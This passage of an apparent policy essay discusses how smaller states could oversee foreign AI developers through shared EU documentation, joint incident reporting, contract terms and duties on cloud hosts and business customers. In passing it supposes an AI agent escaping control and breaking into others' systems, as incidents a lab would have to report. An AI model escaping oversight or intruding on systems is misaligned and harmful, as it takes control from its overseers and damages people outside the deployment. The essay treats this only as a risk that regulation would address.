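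Joint action can also lower the cost of complying. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's real AI leverage* argues that the EU's rules on evaluations, documentation and incident reports are most valuable when they work as one pipeline, so that regulators can audit and reuse the results. A smaller state could accept the file a lab has already prepared for the EU and ask only for a summary of local incidents. In the example above, cutting the cost of complying from €5 million to €2 million would be enough for the developer to comply with one small state acting alone. Cutting that cost is probably easier than persuading several governments to block a popular product.

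Incident reports would be a good place for states to start. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations, warns that a local failure could spread across borders and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. If a lab had to report an escaped agent to one shared contact point, Australia might hear about an intrusion at the same time as the EU. The states would still have to trust one another with details that could help attackers.

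### Duties on cloud hosts and business customers

A state can also regulate local companies that provide or use a foreign model, since it can fine them without another government's help. For example, it could bar banks, hospitals and public agencies from using a model unless its developer has supplied specified safety documents and promised to report incidents. The developer would then have to comply or lose those customers.

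This would probably give a state more leverage over a lab with large business sales than a representative who only passes on letters, and it could work through contracts as well as fines. If Australia's government put a reporting deadline in its contracts for AI services, with compensation for late reports, it would have a contractual claim against a late supplier, which would be easier to enforce abroad than a fine. But a contract would cover only suppliers, and an AI agent can also break into the systems of people who have never bought anything from its developer.

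Cloud hosts are even more useful when a state needs to act quickly, because they can cut off access to a model. A state could also require a host to test an open-weight model before offering it to the public, even if the developer is abroad and doesn't respond. But a small host may lack the skill to find a dangerous capability that the developer missed.

These duties would also burden local companies, which would pay for checks that the foreign developer could do more cheaply. Some would lose access to the best models. Large customers could bargain for the necessary documents, but small ones would often have to accept whatever the developer published. A state could reduce this burden by checking each model once and publishing the result, so that clinics and schools would not each have to repeat the work.

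Pressure on hosts and customers works least well for training and internal use, since neither needs to involve a local company. A host state could make safe internal testing a condition of sale, but to check compliance it would usually need to trust the developer's word or get access to its headquarters, where the home state can send its own inspectors. An agreement with the home state to share incident reports and test results might therefore help a smaller state more than a stronger representative would, as long as the home state was willing to cooperate.
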